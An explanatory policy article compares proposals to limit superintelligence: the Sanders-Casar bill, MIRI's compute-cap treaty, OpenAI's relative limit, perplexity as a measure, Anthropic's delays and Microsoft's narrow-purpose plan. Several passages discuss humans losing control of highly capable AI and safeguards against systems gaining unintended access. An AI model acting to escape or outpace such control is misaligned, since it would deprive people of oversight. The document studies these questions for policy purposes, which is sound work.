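Some people in the industry told Casar that the United States shouldn't pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to seek one with the State Department's help, but the American pause would start immediately. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Cappelletti reported that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. If Congress doesn't pass it before its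 term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies instead agreed to voluntary standards that include independent audits and protections against systems gaining unintended access, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits can show how capable a system is without limiting it.

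### A treaty that counts computing

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and put those between 10^22 and 10^24 under supervision, so inspectors would not have to decide whether a system met the definition.

The treaty's limit of 10^24 operations is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill and a thousandth of the cap that Aguirre suggested. Nvidia's H100, a good AI chip of 2023, does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so a thousand of them would reach the limit in about a month. The treaty would also require countries to declare any group of more than 16 such chips and open it to inspection. Sixteen chips would take about five years to reach the limit, so a secret project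 would have to use many more chips or run for years.

The advantage of counting operations is that a developer knows the number before training starts, and nobody has to choose a panel of experts or argue about what counts as a domain. But the number is a poor predictor of what the model will be able to do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that improved algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in models' abilities. A threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time.

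MIRI's draft tries to solve this problem by also forbidding research that would make training much more efficient. This would work in principle, but it is far harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because inspectors can find a building full of computers more easily than an algorithm that may fit on one page.

### OpenAI's relative limit

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote with the company. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes the proposal's two principles: these limits should evolve, and developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each new threshold of capability.

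OpenAI's proposal permits superhuman AI, and the company considers it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". It objects only to letting machines get too far ahead of people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

OpenAI's reason for a limit, as Altman and Brockman explain it, is that people might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI, meaning AI with exactly the aims it should have, if it were "vastly beyond our understanding". People would then be like Aguirre's chief executive, who approves everything her excellent adviser suggests. The usual argument about loss of control depends instead on the possibility that machines will have bad aims. If Altman and Brockman are right, better alignment alone can't justify removing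 the limit, because people would also need to understand enough of what the machine was doing to be able to refuse.

Downes calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". He has a point, because a limit that can evolve and has no starting value forbids nothing today. But the second principle would restrict companies if someone other than the developer judged the safeguards, because a company would have to stop at each threshold until it had convinced that judge. A company that judges its own safeguards can go ahead whenever it is satisfied with them.

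A limit set relative to human ability also depends on whether the people in the comparison may use AI. If they may, machines might never exceed the permitted lead over people. Otherwise, people's abilities will grow very slowly, and the limit will loosen mainly because somebody decides that the safeguards have improved.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the proposal as an agreement among AI developers. A company that accepted the limit alone would lose customers to its rivals. According to Faisal, OpenAI says that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every leading developer should be willing to promise the same.

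### Perplexity as a measure

Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that companies should publish their models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki suggested that developers could use it to compare their models.

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every point it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. To find its log-perplexity, researchers look up the probability *p* that it gave to the token that really came next, take the logarithm, and average over all *N* tokens:

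log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N)

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity. For instance, if a model assigns probabilities of one half, one quarter and one half to the correct tokens in a three-token text, its log-perplexity is about 0.92 and its perplexity about 2.5. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

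Pachocki also describes a model as a compressor, because predicting text and compressing it are equivalent abilities. Someone who can predict the next word usually doesn't have to store it, so a better predictor can compress the same text into a smaller file.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main log-perplexities that OpenAI released. The right-hand column converts them, assuming natural logarithms:

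| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 |
| The model that began to produce major results in mathematics | About 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | About 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

The differences look small, but they are averages over a huge amount of text. Most tokens are easy to predict. Even a weak model will predict that "of" often follows "the United States". A model can therefore improve its average only by predicting the harder tokens better. For example, being able to do the mathematics helps a model predict the last line of a proof.

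Perplexity has an advantage over counting operations because it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger computers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), calls it a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who considers it a natural metric to track and limit.

### What perplexity leaves out

Perplexity reflects only what a model gains from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, and not what it gains from later stages, such as reinforcement learning, or from reasoning before it answers. Mowshowitz points out that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. A government cap on perplexity set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have permitted nearly all of that progress.

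In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much a cap would slow progress. He studied reasoning models that anyone can download and scored them on an index that combines many tests of ability. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose 52 percent as fast as the best scores overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 to 75 percent. At that rate, progress that now takes a year would take nearly two under a cap.

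Ivanov isn't sure that this applies to the most advanced models, which their developers keep private. It might also underestimate how well companies could adapt. If a law stopped them from improving pretraining, they would move their researchers and computers to the later stages, which might then improve faster than they do now.

Scores are also hard to compare between companies because their models can divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, and the logarithms for the whole text add up to 1,000. If one model divides the text into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250 shorter ones, their log-perplexities are 1.00 and 0.80. That difference is bigger than the one between GPT-4 and the model that began to produce major results in mathematics, but it has nothing to do with ability. Regulators could solve this problem by dividing the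 total by the number of letters instead.

Regulators would find it harder to choose the test text, because a model trained on a lot of one kind of text, such as computer code or novels, will predict that kind well. They would need a secret collection that represented everything they cared about, and developers would try to guess what was in it. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits its own test collection is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artifact of how the company measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

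The most serious problem for OpenAI's purpose is that perplexity does not measure the gap in ability between machines and people. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people were worse at this task than even a small version of GPT-3. By this measure, machines became superhuman years ago, when they still couldn't do most office jobs. A limit on how far machines may outperform people on perplexity would have banned GPT-3, and would not show whether people could control GPT-6.2.

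A regulator could instead base its rules on the abilities observed at particular perplexity values, and require new safeguards at 0.70 because of what happened at 0.76. But nobody knew in advance that mathematical ability would improve so much at 0.76. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which values. A regulator could therefore use perplexity to decide when to run more tests, but not to predict their results.

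### Limits on speed, and limits on purpose

Anthropic's proposals concern how fast AI improves, not how it compares with people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research that would make AI more capable.

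A limit on speed avoids the question of which experts to compare a machine with, and it gives people time to find problems. But it would eventually allow any level of ability, including superintelligence. The delays are also short given the pace of progress. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR reports, they grow about 30 percent in six weeks.

A limit on the speed of AI progress requires a way to measure that progress. Kaplan's post addresses this problem, and his figures on algorithms are a reason not to rely on computing alone. Four days before Kaplan's post, Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests to perplexity but named no concrete test. Capability tests more directly measure what people fear, such as whether a model can hack a network. But METR's tasks became too easy for the best models within about a year, so a legal limit based on such tests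 would constantly need new ones.

Microsoft limits the purpose of its systems instead. In November 2025 it announced a team under Mustafa Suleyman to build "humanist superintelligence". Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* describes this as advanced capabilities built to work in service of "people and humanity". Suleyman wrote that such systems would usually specialize in one field, such as medical diagnosis, and would not have unlimited autonomy.

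This plan resembles a breadth limit because Microsoft would welcome machines that outperform every doctor but avoid building one machine that does everything. However, the plan is too vague to enforce as a rule. Almost every developer would say that its systems serve humanity, and the word "usually" leaves Microsoft free to build a general system.

### Four systems under each proposal

The table applies the proposals to a chess engine that beats every human, Google DeepMind's hurricane model, a leading general model of late 2026 and a thousand copies of that model. It omits the British bill, which has the same aim as the American one but may not share its definition. Some of the verdicts are judgment calls, and a court might disagree with them.

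| Proposal | Chess engine | Hurricane model | Leading general model | A thousand copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, because it still does worse than people at some tasks | Probably allowed, because they share its weaknesses |
| Sanders and Casar's summary: matches or exceeds people across a broad range | Allowed | Allowed | Probably banned | Banned if one copy is |
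| Their bill as introduced: beats people in most domains or tasks | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on which people, and on how the court counts | Usually the same as one copy |
| Their bill's precursor traits | Allowed | Allowed | Probably banned, since it can speed up AI research | Banned if one copy is |
| Their bill's pause, from 10^25 operations | Not covered | Not covered | Work stops if its training reached the threshold | Copying adds no training |
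| MIRI's draft treaty, with its cap of 10^24 operations | Allowed | Allowed | Nobody could train another like it | Inspectors would watch the chips that run them |
| OpenAI's relative limit | Not its target | Not its target | Allowed until somebody sets a limit below it | Unclear |
| A cap on perplexity | No score, as it doesn't predict text | No score | Depends on the cap, but not on its later training | The same score as one copy |
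| Amodei's delays | Unaffected | Unaffected | The next one arrives later | Unaffected |
| Microsoft's plan | Fits | Fits | Fits only if people keep control of it | Depends on what they do and who controls them |

Almost all of these laws and proposals would allow the chess engine and the hurricane model, although both outperform human experts. Politicians and companies have therefore largely accepted superhuman performance in narrow AI systems. No major bill would limit every AI system to the level of human experts.

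As the last column shows, nearly all the proposals are weak at limiting many copies of one AI. A thousand fast copies can do the work of many thousands of people, but their training, perplexity and skill in each field are the same as a single copy's. The Sanders-Casar bill might cover them through its separate rule about disempowering humanity, if a court treated the copies as one system. MIRI's treaty at least lets inspectors know where the copies are running.

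### What the public wants

The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults about expert-level and superhuman AI shortly before it released its statement. It reported that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. About 73 percent wanted strong regulation of advanced AI, and 5 percent favoured developing it quickly with little regulation.

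The 64 percent includes both people who would welcome superhuman AI next year if it passed its safety tests and people who would forbid it forever. A requirement to prove safety is also easy to support in a survey, because the question leaves out what people would lose by waiting. The institute campaigns for a ban, so its questions should be read carefully, though that is no reason to doubt its figures.

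In Britain, the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, another group that campaigns against superintelligence. Sixty percent favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI models, and 87 percent supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. These results suggest that many people prefer testing to a ban.

"Smarter than human" can also mean several things. One person may think of a machine that takes over the world and another of a chess program, and YouGov's figure counts both if they said yes. Both surveys came before the models of 2026, so opinions may have changed. To find out whether the public supports an expert-level limit, a pollster would have to ask about a specific case, such as whether the law should forbid a program that forecasts hurricanes better than any human forecaster.
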